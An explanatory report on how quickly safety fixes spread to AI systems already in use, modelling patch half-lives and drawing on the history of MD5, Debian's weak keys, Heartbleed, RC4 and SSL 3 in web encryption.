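# How fast safety fixes can reach AI systems already in use

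## What counts as a fix and how its spread is measured

Developers release AI models with flaws that they discover only later. A chatbot may turn out to encourage self-harm, or to produce weapons instructions once somebody finds the right wording. The developer can then retrain the model, put a filter around it or take it out of service. None of this protects anyone until it reaches the copies people are using, so the question is how long that takes once a flaw is known and a fix exists.

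A *fix* here is any change that removes or reduces a known flaw. The *installed base* is all copies of a system in use at a given time, whoever runs them. The *lag* is the time from when a flaw becomes public until a stated share of the installed base has the fix. The share matters because half of the copies may get the fix within a month while the last 5% stay vulnerable for years.

### The four stages of the lag

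Security researchers have long split the life of a software flaw into dated events, and four stretches between those events are useful here:

- **Discovery to fix:** someone finds the flaw, and the maker produces a remedy.
- **Fix to first adoption:** the remedy reaches the first copies in use.
- **Adoption to majority:** it spreads to more than half of them.
- **Majority to refusal:** other systems stop dealing with the old version, so that a copy nobody has updated no longer works.

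Outsiders usually can't see when the first stage starts. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered machine-readable records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the public disclosure of 98% of them but found patch evidence for only 15.7%. No record showed when the maker first heard of the problem, so the lag has to be measured from when the flaw became publicly known.

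Where a patch followed disclosure, their median gap was 13.3 days, though most of their patch dates come from two large companies, Red Hat and Microsoft. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) looked at about 9,800 software projects and found a median of 34 days, with a one-in-five chance that a flaw was still open after 150 days. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.) They counted only fixes made within a year of the flaw's publication, so their figures understate the delay. They also measured to the last code change that mentions the flaw, which makes the delay look longer.

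A finished fix can then be delayed because many products contain code that somebody else wrote. A fix to that code helps a product's users only when the product's maker ships it. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, found 80 flaws in code that two applications shared. The patches for the two applications came out a median of 11 days apart, and at most 118 days apart.

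The same researchers followed ten popular Windows programs on 8.4 million machines over five years. Patching half of the vulnerable machines took a median of 45 days overall and 18 days for machines belonging to security analysts. Chrome, which updated itself in every version they studied, was the only program whose patches reached 90% of vulnerable machines for more than nine in ten of its groups of flaws.

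Refusal differs from the other stages because it follows from a decision to switch off the old version and can happen on a single day, while updates spread owner by owner.

### A formula for the unfixed share

One formula describes the spread of a fix well enough for rough work:

S(t) = L + (1 − L) × 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the share of the installed base still unfixed t days after the fix became available. Statisticians call this a survival function, which gives the probability that an event, here the repair, has not happened by time t. L is the share that never gets fixed, the *long tail*. The *half-life* h is the time it takes for half of the unfixed copies outside the long tail to get the fix.

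If the half-life is 30 days and the long tail is 5%, the fixable 95% of copies halves three times in 90 days, to 11.9%. Adding the 5% leaves about 17% of copies unfixed. After 180 days, 6.5% are unfixed, and the share then levels off toward 5%.

Rearranging the formula gives the wait for any target. The unfixed share falls to s after h × log₂((1 − L)/(s − L)) days. In the example, 90% of copies have the fix after about 127 days. Adding Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's 13-day median for producing the patch brings the lag to around 140 days. Coverage never reaches 95%, because the tail alone is 5%.

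The 30-day half-life comes from Qualys, a security company. Its *Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0*, which drew on 104 million scans the company made in 2008, defined half-life as the time for a flaw's occurrence to fall by half. *Laws 2.0 Declared* (2009) put it at 30 days for critical flaws, ranging from 21 days in service industries to 51 in manufacturing, and added that owners never fully fix a large percentage of flaws. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models patching as the same kind of exponential decay but gives a slower estimate. In its baseline, about half of all flaws have half of their patches in place within about 100 days. It also notes that some systems may never be able to take the patch, which L accounts for here.

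*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives newer figures for checking the shape. It reports data that Qualys supplied for Verizon's yearly study of breaches, covering flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after a flaw joined the list, up from 27% the year before, and the share still open eventually levelled off at 9%. If L is 9%, the half-life is between 15 and 16 days.

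The 2025 and 2008 counts start at different points, so the apparent doubling in speed may not be real. The 2025 count starts when a flaw joins the list, which is often months after the patch in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's records. Shortening h and shrinking L are also separate tasks, and the 2025 curve has a faster start but a larger tail than the worked example. It is well ahead at first, but the two are level by about day 135, and after that the worked example has fewer vulnerable copies.

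The formula assumes a steady rate, but actual rates vary. Nappa and colleagues found that patching started fast and then slowed, and that machines became vulnerable again when their owners installed an older program containing the flawed code. A date of refusal would appear as a sudden drop in the curve.

### How web encryption works

Some of the best measurements of how a fix spreads come from the encryption of web traffic, which uses a protocol called TLS (older versions were called SSL). When a browser opens a secure page, it first sends the server a list of the protocol versions and ciphers (encryption methods) it supports. The server picks from the list, and both sides use that choice for the rest of the exchange.

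Encryption alone does not establish who is at the other end. To identify itself, the server presents a *certificate*, a small file stating that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. A *certificate authority*, or CA, checks that the applicant controls the address and signs the certificate with its own key. The maker of the browser or operating system supplies and updates a list of authorities whose signatures the browser accepts. If a certificate does not lead back to an authority on the list, the browser shows a warning.

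Most authorities keep the listed key locked away and use it only to sign a few working keys, which sign the certificates of ordinary websites. The browser follows this short chain back to the list. Anyone who could forge an authority's signature could impersonate any website, as long as browsers kept accepting signatures of that kind.

A flaw may therefore lie in a program, a cipher or the signatures on certificates. Depending on where it lies, the server's operator, the browser's maker or the certificate authority may have to act, and often all three must.

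### Use and support

Researchers measure the spread of a fix on the web in two main ways, by monitoring traffic and by scanning servers. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) used both. The opening messages of a TLS connection travel unencrypted, so a monitor on the network can record which options the browser offered and which the server picked. The study's monitors, mostly at North American universities and research networks, logged 319 billion connections between 2012 and 2018. In a scan, a program tries to connect to every IPv4 address, the older and more common type of internet address, and records how each server responds. The study's scan data came from Censys, a project that runs these scans regularly.

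Watching traffic measures *use*, meaning the protocol versions that connections use, while scanning can measure *support*, meaning the versions a system would still accept. The two can differ widely. In February 2018, fewer than one connection in 10,000 used SSL 3, a version of the protocol dating from 1996, but in May of that year just under a quarter of servers would still accept it. SSL 3 was rarely used because nearly every browser and server had a better version in common and picked that.

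The right measure depends on the danger. If the worry is that ordinary traffic is readable, the relevant measure is how much traffic still uses the old version. But some attacks force two modern systems to fall back to an old version that both still support, and low use doesn't protect against those. Support for the old version may not fall until someone refuses to accept it, even though its use falls as most systems adopt the new one.

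Each method also has its own weaknesses. Traffic counts give most weight to busy websites, while scans count a forgotten device the same as a bank's server. Scans also miss programs such as document readers, which do not respond to network requests. Nappa and colleagues measured these programs using data from Symantec security software installed on the machines.

The measured spread of a fix also depends on the unit counted. By Abbasi's figures, organisations had closed 65% of listed flaw instances within four weeks in 2025. According to Verizon's own report on the same list and year, quoted by the security news site CyberScoop, organisations fully remediated just 26% of the flaws, and the median time to a full patch was 43 days. Part of the difference is probably that one missed machine adds only a single open instance to the first count but keeps a flaw from counting as fully remediated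 in the second.

### Who can fix an AI model

The first question about an AI model is where the copy runs. A *hosted model* runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, and users reach it over the network. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights (the trained parameters that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run.

The main kinds of fix are these:

| Fix | What changes | Hosted model | Downloaded open weights |
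|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message | The provider edits them once for everyone using that product | Each operator writes its own |
| Filter | A separate program that blocks dangerous requests or answers | The provider switches it on | Each operator has to install it and can switch it off |
| New weights | The model itself | The provider swaps the model, at once or version by version | The developer publishes a new version, and each operator decides whether to take it |
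| Withdrawal | Access to the model | The provider stops serving it | The developer or a download site removes the files, and existing copies keep running |

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list milder steps in *Deployment Corrections*, such as blocking particular users, capping the number of requests and cutting off a model's access to outside tools. They also point out that further training often steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying capability, so this fix reduces a flaw but may not eliminate it.

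*Withdrawal* here means removing a system because of a problem; a planned end of service is a *retirement*. Withdrawal is the bluntest fix, and it gets harder with time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on either.

Even when a provider hosts a model, customers may not all get new weights at once. They can request a model by an *alias*, a name whose contents the provider can change, or by the name of a *snapshot*, which is one fixed version. Anthropic's aliases "update over time", according to its documentation as quoted in *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat from May 2024 while putting several successive model versions behind it. A customer who calls the alias gets the new weights automatically, but one who has chosen a snapshot, perhaps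 to keep a tested product stable, stays on the old weights until somebody changes the name in the code or the provider retires the snapshot. Most requests may therefore go to the repaired model while the provider still supports the flawed one for anyone who requests it by name.

When a model's weights are open, whoever holds a copy decides whether to apply a fix. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call filters shipped with such models trivial to disable. They note that in 2025 OpenAI reversed a faulty update to its hosted GPT-4o, but could not have reversed that year's release of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise say that hosts can roll out updates to everyone, while open-weight developers cannot guarantee that users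 will adopt them. Many people also build *derivatives*, models made from another by further training, merging or compression, and fixing the original does not automatically fix these.

Whether a fix can be applied depends more on who runs a particular copy of a model than on which model it is. A cloud company that serves an open-weight model to its customers can filter or replace its copy as fully as a developer could, regardless of what happens to downloaded copies.

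### Why cryptography is the comparison

There is little data on past AI fixes from which to measure h and L directly. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample expose dated or versioned model names, but only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently refers to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have difficulty tracking where open-weight models spread and who uses them.

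Cryptography has public dates for its flaws and internet-wide measurements of how broken methods were replaced, both of which AI lacks. The measurements cover how often a method is used and how many systems still support it. The comparison with AI is loose in places, but the web does contain both copies that update themselves, as Chrome does, and copies that may go years without an update. In the traffic Kotzias and colleagues studied, more than a fifth of the connections they could fingerprint came from software whose opening message had not changed in over 1,200 days. They took this as a sign that much of that software had not been updated since 2014.

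## 1996 to 2014: MD5, weak Debian keys and Heartbleed

Until about 2014, people who found a flaw in web encryption generally announced it and left operators to act. Three cases from those years are well documented. MD5, a function that certificate authorities used when signing certificates, weakened over many years. In 2008, Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, turned out to have been producing guessable keys. Heartbleed, found in 2014, was a programming error that let attackers read a server's memory.

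### MD5 and the forged authority

A certificate authority signs a certificate's *hash* rather than the whole file. The hash is a short string of fixed length that a *hash function* computes from a file of any length. MD5, a hash function from 1991, produces 128-bit hashes. There are far more possible files than hashes, so some files must share one. Two files with the same hash are called a *collision*, and a signature on either is valid for both.

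With a sound 128-bit hash function, an attacker would need about 2^64 attempts to find a collision, meaning two files with the same hash, and about 2^128 to match the hash of an existing file. Researchers broke only MD5's resistance to collisions. An attacker could prepare two certificates with the same hash, get an authority to sign the harmless one, and copy the signature to the other, but could not forge a certificate to match a bank's existing one.

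Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, carried out this attack on a real authority. MD5 reads a file in blocks and updates a running state after each one. Once two files reach the same state, they still collide whatever identical text follows. The team could take two different openings, P and P′, and compute filler C and C′ so that

MD5(P‖C‖S) = MD5(P′‖C′‖S)

for any shared ending S, where ‖ means "followed by". One opening described an ordinary website and the other an intermediate certificate authority. RapidSSL, a commercial authority, signed the website certificate. The team copied the signature to the second certificate and could then issue certificates for any website, which all common browsers would have accepted. The attack depended on predicting what RapidSSL would write into the certificate, so the team suggested random serial numbers as a stopgap.

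The proper fix was to replace MD5 with a different hash function. Even the first versions of Internet Explorer and Mozilla supported MD5's successor, SHA-1, according to Prince in *SHA-1 Deprecation*. Yet six authorities were still using MD5 at the end of 2008, according to Finney (2008), who summarised the attack for a cryptography mailing list. About 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates the team had collected were signed with MD5, and RapidSSL had issued 97% of those.

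The length of the lag depends on which date is used for the discovery that MD5 was flawed. Sotirov and colleagues date the first design weaknesses to 1993, while a 2014 notice from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gives 1995. The table starts from 1996, when the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's inner function. Collisions in the full function followed in 2004.

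| Software that began refusing MD5 certificates | Date | Since 1996 weakness | Since 2004 collisions | Since forged authority (December 2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's iOS 5 | October 2011 | 15 years | 7 years | 2 years 9 months |
| Chrome | December 2011 | 15 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| Firefox 16 | October 2012 | 16 years | 8 years | 3 years 9 months |
| Windows, by automatic update | February 2014 | 18 years | 9½ years | 5 years 1 month |

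The Apple date comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2011-3427* (2011), a Spanish government record of the flaw. Prince dates the end of MD5 in browsers to 2013, the year Microsoft offered Windows users an optional update. Microsoft (2013) delayed the automatic version until 11 February 2014 so customers could first check what it would break. Rapid7 (2014), a security company, reported that the update went out that month.

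Part of the delay occurred because companies decided the problem was someone else's responsibility. After the 2008 attack, Microsoft advised certificate authorities to stop signing with MD5 but issued no update, because the flaw was not in a Microsoft product. Chromium's developers recalled authorities arguing for years that random serial numbers were enough protection.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, did set a deadline. Its *Dates for Phasing out MD5-based signatures and 1024-bit moduli* (Wilson, 2010), first posted that April, gave authorities until 30 June 2011. The authorities had already stopped issuing MD5 certificates, but many websites still had old ones. In *Stop accepting MD5 as a hash algorithm in signatures*, Brian Smith found about 8,400 of these in data from December 2010, nearly all from one Equifax authority.

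Refusing certificates signed with MD5 took little programming, because Mozilla already had a switch for it and only needed to change the default. Firefox missed the deadline anyway. In 2012 developers turned MD5 off in test versions, then turned it back on because they wanted a clearer error message and a warning to companies that issued their own certificates. The change shipped in Firefox 16.

Chrome had been the first big desktop browser to stop accepting MD5, which broke some companies' security products. Its developers concluded that certificate authorities and software makers would keep using a weak method for as long as browsers accepted it, and they soon applied that lesson to SHA-1. The wait was also risky. Flame, malware discovered in 2012, exploited MD5 collisions by a method that no researcher had published.

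Some support for MD5 continued after browser makers decided to drop it. Microsoft's *MD5 signature hash deprecation and your infrastructure* exempted certificates that companies issued for their own use. Mraz (2014), in *Certificates signed with MD5 algorithm are now rejected*, wrote that by late 2014 MD5 certificates had disappeared from public websites but could still turn up on private networks.

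### Debian's guessable keys

A few browser makers could end most of the danger from MD5, but people running individual servers had to do most of the work to deal with the flaw that Debian announced on 13 May 2008.

In September 2006 Debian changed its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to stop a testing tool from flagging errors. The change also removed almost all the randomness from key generation. Keys then depended only on the process ID, one of 32,768 numbers that the system assigns to running programs, and a few details of the machine. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) counted nine relevant machine configurations, giving 294,912 possible keys of each length. An attacker could generate them all within days and look up the private key of any affected server.

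In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), a programmer describes coming across the flaw nearly a year before it was announced and not reporting it.

Correcting OpenSSL did not replace the weak keys it had already generated. Each operator had to create a new key and, in most cases, obtain a new certificate. From 17 May, four days after the announcement, Yilek and colleagues connected daily to about 59,000 servers that people on a California university's network had visited. They found weak keys on 751. When the survey ended 173 days later, 30% of the servers vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable.

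If every server would eventually have been fixed, that is a half-life of about 100 days. Progress was slower when measured by certificate instead of by server, with 49% remaining unfixed and a half-life of about 168 days. The two measures differ because some certificates were used on many servers, and owners replaced those sooner.

The survey missed the first four days, when the most diligent operators would have replaced their weak keys. Yilek and colleagues looked for these early replacements in records from VeriSign, then the largest certificate authority, and found little sign of them among its customers.

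The curve also differed from those in earlier studies of serious flaws, which had typically found a half-life of 10 to 20 days followed by almost no change. Here, replacement beyond that seen on servers with sound keys increased until about day 45, and weak keys were still disappearing after five months. Routine expiry probably accounts for much of the late progress, and may have led some owners to fix the flaw without intending to. Certificates lasted a year or two, and 34% of all the servers surveyed changed theirs during the study.

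Operators also had some reason to wait. Most browsers did not check whether an authority had cancelled a certificate, so an attacker with the old key could keep impersonating a site after its owner had switched to a new one. The new key mainly protected against eavesdropping, which does more harm each day it continues. An operator who had already waited a month could easily think another week would make little difference.

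Certificate authorities could have made site owners replace weak keys by refusing to certify them. The major authorities tried, but Yilek and colleagues found 24 cases in which an authority issued a new certificate for the same weak key.

The weak keys stayed in use for years. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, cites a 2013 count of 31,111 machines that still used them for SSH, a protocol for logging in remotely. These were 0.34% of the SSH machines with that type of key. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* reports that attackers were still exploiting the flaw in 2024.

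### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was another serious flaw in OpenSSL, this time in the original library and not just Debian's copy. The project released a fix on 7 April 2014. At the time, it had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations (Walden, 2020, *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*).

The flaw was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one end of a TLS connection check that the other is still there. The sender sends a short message and states its length, and the receiver sends the same message back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key.

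Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet repeatedly to see who had patched. Their first scan came two days after the announcement, so the share vulnerable at the outset is an estimate. They worked it out for HTTPS sites, meaning those that offer encrypted connections, among the million most popular websites:

- **Upper bound:** 60% of these sites had the heartbeat feature on 9 April, and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected. Multiplying the two gives 55%.
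- **Lower bound:** before the announcement, 32.6% of sites in a separate survey supported newer TLS versions that OpenSSL had introduced alongside the heartbeat. Of those, 72.7% ran affected software, which gives 24%.

The first scan, on 9 April, found only 11.5% still vulnerable. By 4 June, 58 days after disclosure, the figure was 3.1%. The scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers, so the true figures were slightly higher.

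The biggest sites fixed the flaw fastest, and only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable after 22 hours. Some had a head start. Google, which found the flaw, patched its servers on 21 March, and the network companies CloudFlare and Akamai learned of it before the public did. Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, had no advance notice.

Other counts add points to the curve. Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) scanned all of IPv4 on four consecutive days. CERT.at's *Heartbleed in Österreich* (2014), from Austria's computer emergency team, tracked servers under the country's .at domain. Kotzias and colleagues put the vulnerable share of servers at 0.32% in May 2018. The half-lives below are calculated from the counts, assuming that no servers stay vulnerable permanently.

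| Period | Population | Vulnerable at start and end | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 April 2014 | Top-million HTTPS sites (Durumeric and colleagues) | 24–55% → 11.5% | 1–2 days |
| 10–11 April | All IPv4 (Kudelski Security) | 1.76 million → 1.60 million | 7 days |
| 12–13 April, a weekend | All IPv4 (Kudelski Security) | 1.50 million → 1.47 million | 29 days |
| 9 April–4 June | Top-million HTTPS sites (Durumeric and colleagues) | 11.5% → 3.1% | 30 days |
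| 19 April–end of July | Austrian web servers (CERT.at) | 1,850 → 740 | 78 days |
| June 2014–May 2018 | IPv4 servers (Durumeric and colleagues; Kotzias and colleagues) | 1.9% → 0.32% | About 18 months |

The populations differ, and the last row combines two separate studies, so it is only a rough guide. The 30-day figure also does not show that patching almost stopped after the first month. Of the top-million sites vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had patched within a month of the announcement. That alone would reduce the vulnerable share from 11.5% to 3.1%, the level Durumeric and colleagues measured on 4 June.

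### Why patching slows down

The patching rate can fall even if no operator loses interest. Suppose half of all vulnerable servers belong to careful operators with a half-life of one day, and half to operators with a half-life of 60 days. About 26% of the servers get the fix on the first day. After a week, more than 99% of those still vulnerable belong to the slow group, and the overall half-life is close to 60 days. Neither group has slowed down, but the fast one has nearly run out of servers to patch.

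Durumeric and colleagues identified more than 70 kinds of vulnerable product, including printers, security cameras and a pizza shop's sales system. On 24 April such devices made up 56% of the machines they found still vulnerable, and many probably had no patch that their owners could install.

Lack of awareness seems to have mattered less. The team surveyed operators who had replied favourably to a warning about their vulnerable servers. All 17 who answered already knew about Heartbleed and had done some patching. The most common reasons they gave for still having vulnerable servers were that they did not control them or that their own scans had missed them. However, operators who answer such a survey are likely to be more conscientious than most.

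Patching also came in jumps when one company ran many servers. Ten networks, most of them hosting or cloud providers, held 57% of the vulnerable machines on 9 April but under 9% of all HTTPS machines. Between 22 and 23 April the vulnerable share of IPv4 fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because a few hosting companies updated their systems. A smooth half-life describes patching better when servers belong to thousands of independent owners than when a few companies run many of them.

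### Replacing keys and revoking certificates

A patched server no longer leaked memory, but an attacker might already have its private key. To be safe, the operator also had to create a new key, get a certificate for it, and ask the authority to *revoke* the old certificate by publishing a notice that browsers should no longer trust it.

Few operators went that far. Durumeric and colleagues tracked the top-million sites that were still vulnerable on 9 April. These are the results within a month of the announcement:

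| Step | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Patched OpenSSL | 73% |
| Replaced the certificate | 10.1% |
| Replaced the certificate and used a new key | About 8.7% |
| Replaced the certificate and revoked the old one | About 1.9% |

Among sites that replaced their certificates, 14% kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. The last two rows follow from these figures.

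These sites had not patched in the first two days, so they were slower than average. Among all HTTPS sites in the top million, including many that had never been vulnerable, 23% replaced their certificates between 9 and 30 April and only 4% revoked them.

Debian users had replaced their certificates faster than server operators did after Heartbleed, although operators patched Heartbleed faster than Debian users had replaced their keys. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that certificате replacement was slower after Heartbleed because the damage was less certain. Anyone could compute a weak Debian key, but a Heartbleed key was compromised only if someone had attacked the server before it was patched and happened to retrieve the key.

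Revocation was also expensive. CloudFlare had all its customers' certificates revoked and estimated the cost of distributing the longer revocation list at $400,000 a month. Certificate authorities together processed about as many revocations in three months as in the previous three years.

Website users also needed to change their passwords, which might have leaked. By the end of April, only four in ten internet users had changed any, according to *Only 4 in 10 Internet Users Changed Passwords After Heartbleed, Poll Finds* (Fitzpatrick, 2014).

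### Writing to the operators

Three weeks after the announcement, when patching had almost stopped, Durumeric and colleagues tried emailing the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They excluded devices such as printers, as well as addresses whose listed contacts did not manage the machines, which left about 150,000 servers.

The researchers divided the contacts at random into two groups. Group A received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable servers and a link to instructions. Group B received the same email on 7 May and served as the control group until then. The researchers counted a contact as having responded once at least one server on its list was patched.

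| Time after the first emails | Group A, notified | Group B, not yet notified |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the share of contacts that had started patching was 12.7 percentage points higher in the notified group than in the control group, a relative increase of 47%. The number yet to start had a half-life of about 11 days with an email and 18 days without one. Judging by the control group, roughly two-thirds of the notified contacts that had started would probably have done so anyway.

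An operator with hundreds of vulnerable servers counted as having patched once it fixed one of them, so the figures cannot show how many servers were patched because of the emails. They also cannot show whether the emails left fewer operators unpatched in the long run or only hurried those who would have patched later anyway. Both groups levelled off at around 57% after group B got its email, but by then there was no unnotified group to compare them with.

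Still, sending an email took little effort and worked even when it seemed to go unread. More than three-quarters of contacts never replied, but 59% of the ones who didn't reply had begun patching within three weeks.

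## 2013 to 2026: how browsers removed RC4, SSL 3 and SHA-1

After Heartbleed, researchers could only ask server operators to act. Browser makers had more power, because most website owners will fix a site that browsers won't open. From 2013, they phased out the RC4 cipher, SSL 3 (the 1996 version of the encryption protocol) and SHA-1 (the hash function that had replaced MD5 in certificates).

The best evidence on RC4 and SSL 3 comes from Kotzias and colleagues, whose traffic records and server scans show that use of both had fallen a long way before browsers stopped accepting them.

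### RC4, a fix that became a flaw

Most TLS ciphers of the time encrypted data in blocks, usually in CBC mode. In this mode, the sender mixes each block with the previous encrypted block so that repeated text doesn't produce repeated output. The first block needs a starting value instead, and in TLS 1.0 an eavesdropper could predict it. BEAST, a 2011 attack, used this to test guesses about a block recorded earlier. The attacker got the victim's browser to encrypt chosen text and compared the output with that block. A match meant the guess was right, and enough guesses could reveal a login cookie.

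RC4, a cipher from 1987, combines a message with a stream of random-looking bytes instead of encrypting it in blocks, so BEAST did not work against it. Almost every browser and server already supported RC4. Ristic (2011), in *Mitigating the BEAST attack on TLS*, told operators that the only reliable defence was to put RC4 first in a server's list of ciphers.

Some testers then turned the advice into a requirement. *How good is client-side support for RC4?* (Ristic, 2012) mentions a company that failed a payment-card security test because its server still had other ciphers switched on. At the start of 2013, SSL Labs, a service that grades servers, began marking down sites that did not use RC4 for connections using older protocol versions, according to Qualys' *Is BEAST Still a Threat?* (2013).

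In March 2013, a team of cryptographers announced much better attacks on RC4. Some values turn up more often than they should in the bytes RC4 generates. If a browser sends the same cookie repeatedly, an attacker who records enough encrypted copies can use this bias to work out the cookie. Ristic (2013) wrote in *RC4 in TLS is broken* that operators had adopted RC4 "grudgingly" and that, by some estimates, it now encrypted about half of all TLS traffic.

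Operators had two flawed options. The ciphers without either problem existed only in TLS 1.2, which about 18% of the servers in SSL Labs' survey supported that September. Qualys stopped penalising sites for BEAST the same month. RC4's weakness affected everyone and had no patch, whereas most browsers had already dealt with BEAST by splitting messages so that attackers could no longer predict the starting value. Apple's Safari was the main exception. In January 2014 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, admitted in *Killing RC4 (softly)* that it had recommended RC4 too.

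It is unclear how many servers switched to RC4 because of the original advice. Ristic wrote that the advice increased RC4's use, but Kotzias and colleagues saw no significant rise after BEAST. Their monitoring started in February 2012, so it would have missed operators who switched in the first few months.

### Who started the decline

RC4 encrypted 60% of connections in August 2013 and almost none by March 2018. Browsers' removal of RC4 does not explain this decline, because the dates do not match.

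The study recorded both the ciphers that browsers offered and those that servers chose. Connections that used RC4 began to decline almost 18 months before the big drop in connections that offered it, because server operators had stopped choosing RC4 while browsers still offered it.

Browsers may still have helped by adding support for better ciphers. Chrome began supporting TLS 1.2 on 20 August 2013, the month from which the study measures RC4's fall. Safari and Internet Explorer followed that autumn, and Firefox in February 2014. Use of the newer ciphers rose sharply from late 2013. A server already set to prefer them would have stopped using RC4 as soon as its visitors' browsers updated, without any action by its operator. But the attacks of March 2013 gave operators a reason to change their settings at about the same time, and traffic counts can't separate the two causes.

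Browser makers were nervous about removing RC4 outright. In the Firefox bug report *Stop offering RC4 in the first handshakes*, mt suggested that if the developers were "too scared to disable RC4", they could at least stop offering it on the first attempt to connect. Firefox 36 did this in February 2015, and from May Firefox offered RC4 only to a list of approved sites. That year, researchers recovered RC4-encrypted cookies within 52 hours (The Register, 2015).

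On 1 September 2015 Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would disable RC4 early in 2016. Mozilla's *Deprecating the RC4 Cipher* (2015) describes the move as coordinated. Acting together mattered because, as Kotzias and colleagues point out, users may switch browsers when one refuses to open a site that another still opens.

The removal broke very little. SecurityWeek quoted Google's figure that only 0.13% of HTTPS connections by Chrome users who shared statistics still used RC4.

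RC4 had probably been in decline for more than 18 months when Chrome and Microsoft's browsers removed it. Kotzias and colleagues date the removal to May 2015, but Langley (2015), in *Intent to deprecate*, and Microsoft (2015) announced it only that September. The drop in offers of RC4 at the start of 2015 fits Firefox's change better. By the companies' own dates, the decline had lasted about two and a half years before the removal.

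### Why servers kept supporting it

Server support for the old options fell far more slowly than their use. The half-lives in this table are calculated from the study's figures, on the assumption that every server would eventually drop the old option.

| What the surveys counted | Earlier | Later | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular sites that accept RC4 | 92.8% (October 2013) | 19.1% (2018) | About 2 years |
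| Servers that pick RC4 from an older Chrome's list | 11.2% (September 2015) | 3.4% (May 2018) | About 19 months |
| Servers that accept SSL 3 | Over 45% (September 2015) | Just under 25% (May 2018) | About 3 years |

The survey of about 150,000 popular sites found 4,248 that accepted only RC4 in October 2013, and one by 2018. Such sites would lose their visitors once browsers refused RC4. Owners whose sites also accepted better ciphers had little reason to look at the setting again, since they would lose nothing by leaving RC4 on.

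Leaving RC4 on made some connections weaker than they needed to be, because some servers picked it even when the browser offered something stronger. For example, the website of Bank Mellat, one of Iran's largest banks, switched to a modern cipher only when the researchers removed RC4 from the list of ciphers they offered.

Some of the remaining RC4 traffic came from equipment between the browser and the server. Cloudflare's *End of the road for RC4* traced RC4 connections, apparently from up-to-date browsers, to schools, hospitals and other large institutions, mostly in the United States and Brazil. The browsers were current, but devices that intercepted and inspected encrypted traffic on these networks made their own connections to servers using older ciphers.

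### SSL 3 and the POODLE attack

TLS 1.0 replaced SSL 3 in 1999, but browsers kept SSL 3 as a fallback and retried failed connections with older protocols. Qualys warned in September 2013 that an attacker could fake such failures and push any major browser down to SSL 3. The POODLE attack, which researchers published in 2014, combined this downgrade with a flaw in how SSL 3 pads the last block of a message. SSL 3's only alternative to block ciphers was RC4, which was also weak, so the only real remedy was to disable SSL 3.

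Kotzias and colleagues saw no significant SSL 3 traffic after mid-2014. The decline began before the POODLE attack was published, and they suggest that news of it may have circulated early. Ordinary replacement of old equipment would have looked the same in their traffic data, so the data don't favor either explanation.

Chrome then removed the fallback to SSL 3 in November 2014, Firefox in March 2015 and Safari in September 2015. This protected people with updated browsers even if a server still accepted SSL 3, but also removed most of the pressure on server operators to turn the protocol off.

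The share of servers that still accepted SSL 3 in 2018, about four years after the attack, therefore overstates the immediate danger, because the people exposed were mainly those using old browsers that could still fall back to SSL 3. Kotzias and colleagues worry more about attacks that nobody has found yet. For instance, a bug in a server's neglected SSL 3 code might let an attacker forge signatures on connections that use the newest version of TLS.

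The few connections still using SSL 3 in February 2018 went to 1,789 servers. The four busiest belonged to Wayport and to Symantec, which sold security software and certificates.

### Software that stayed the same for years

Operators cite old programs as one reason for keeping old options, and the study found many such programs. It identified programs by a *fingerprint*, the combination of ciphers and other options in a connection's opening message. The researchers collected 1,684 fingerprints of known software, which accounted for about 69% of the connections that had the data needed for fingerprinting.

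Of the fingerprints the researchers saw, 1,203 appeared over a span of more than 1,200 days and accounted for 21.75% of fingerprinted connections. The researchers could identify the software behind 343 of these fingerprints, which included versions of Safari, Chrome, Firefox and Apple's mail program, as well as software built into iPads and Android phones.

The 21.75% includes every connection with those fingerprints, even those from 2014 and 2015, when many of the programs were current, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of traffic in 2018 came from software abandoned in 2014. It does show that some copies of widely used programs went more than three years without a change in their opening message. An update can leave that message unchanged, though the researchers thought this unlikely over so long a period.

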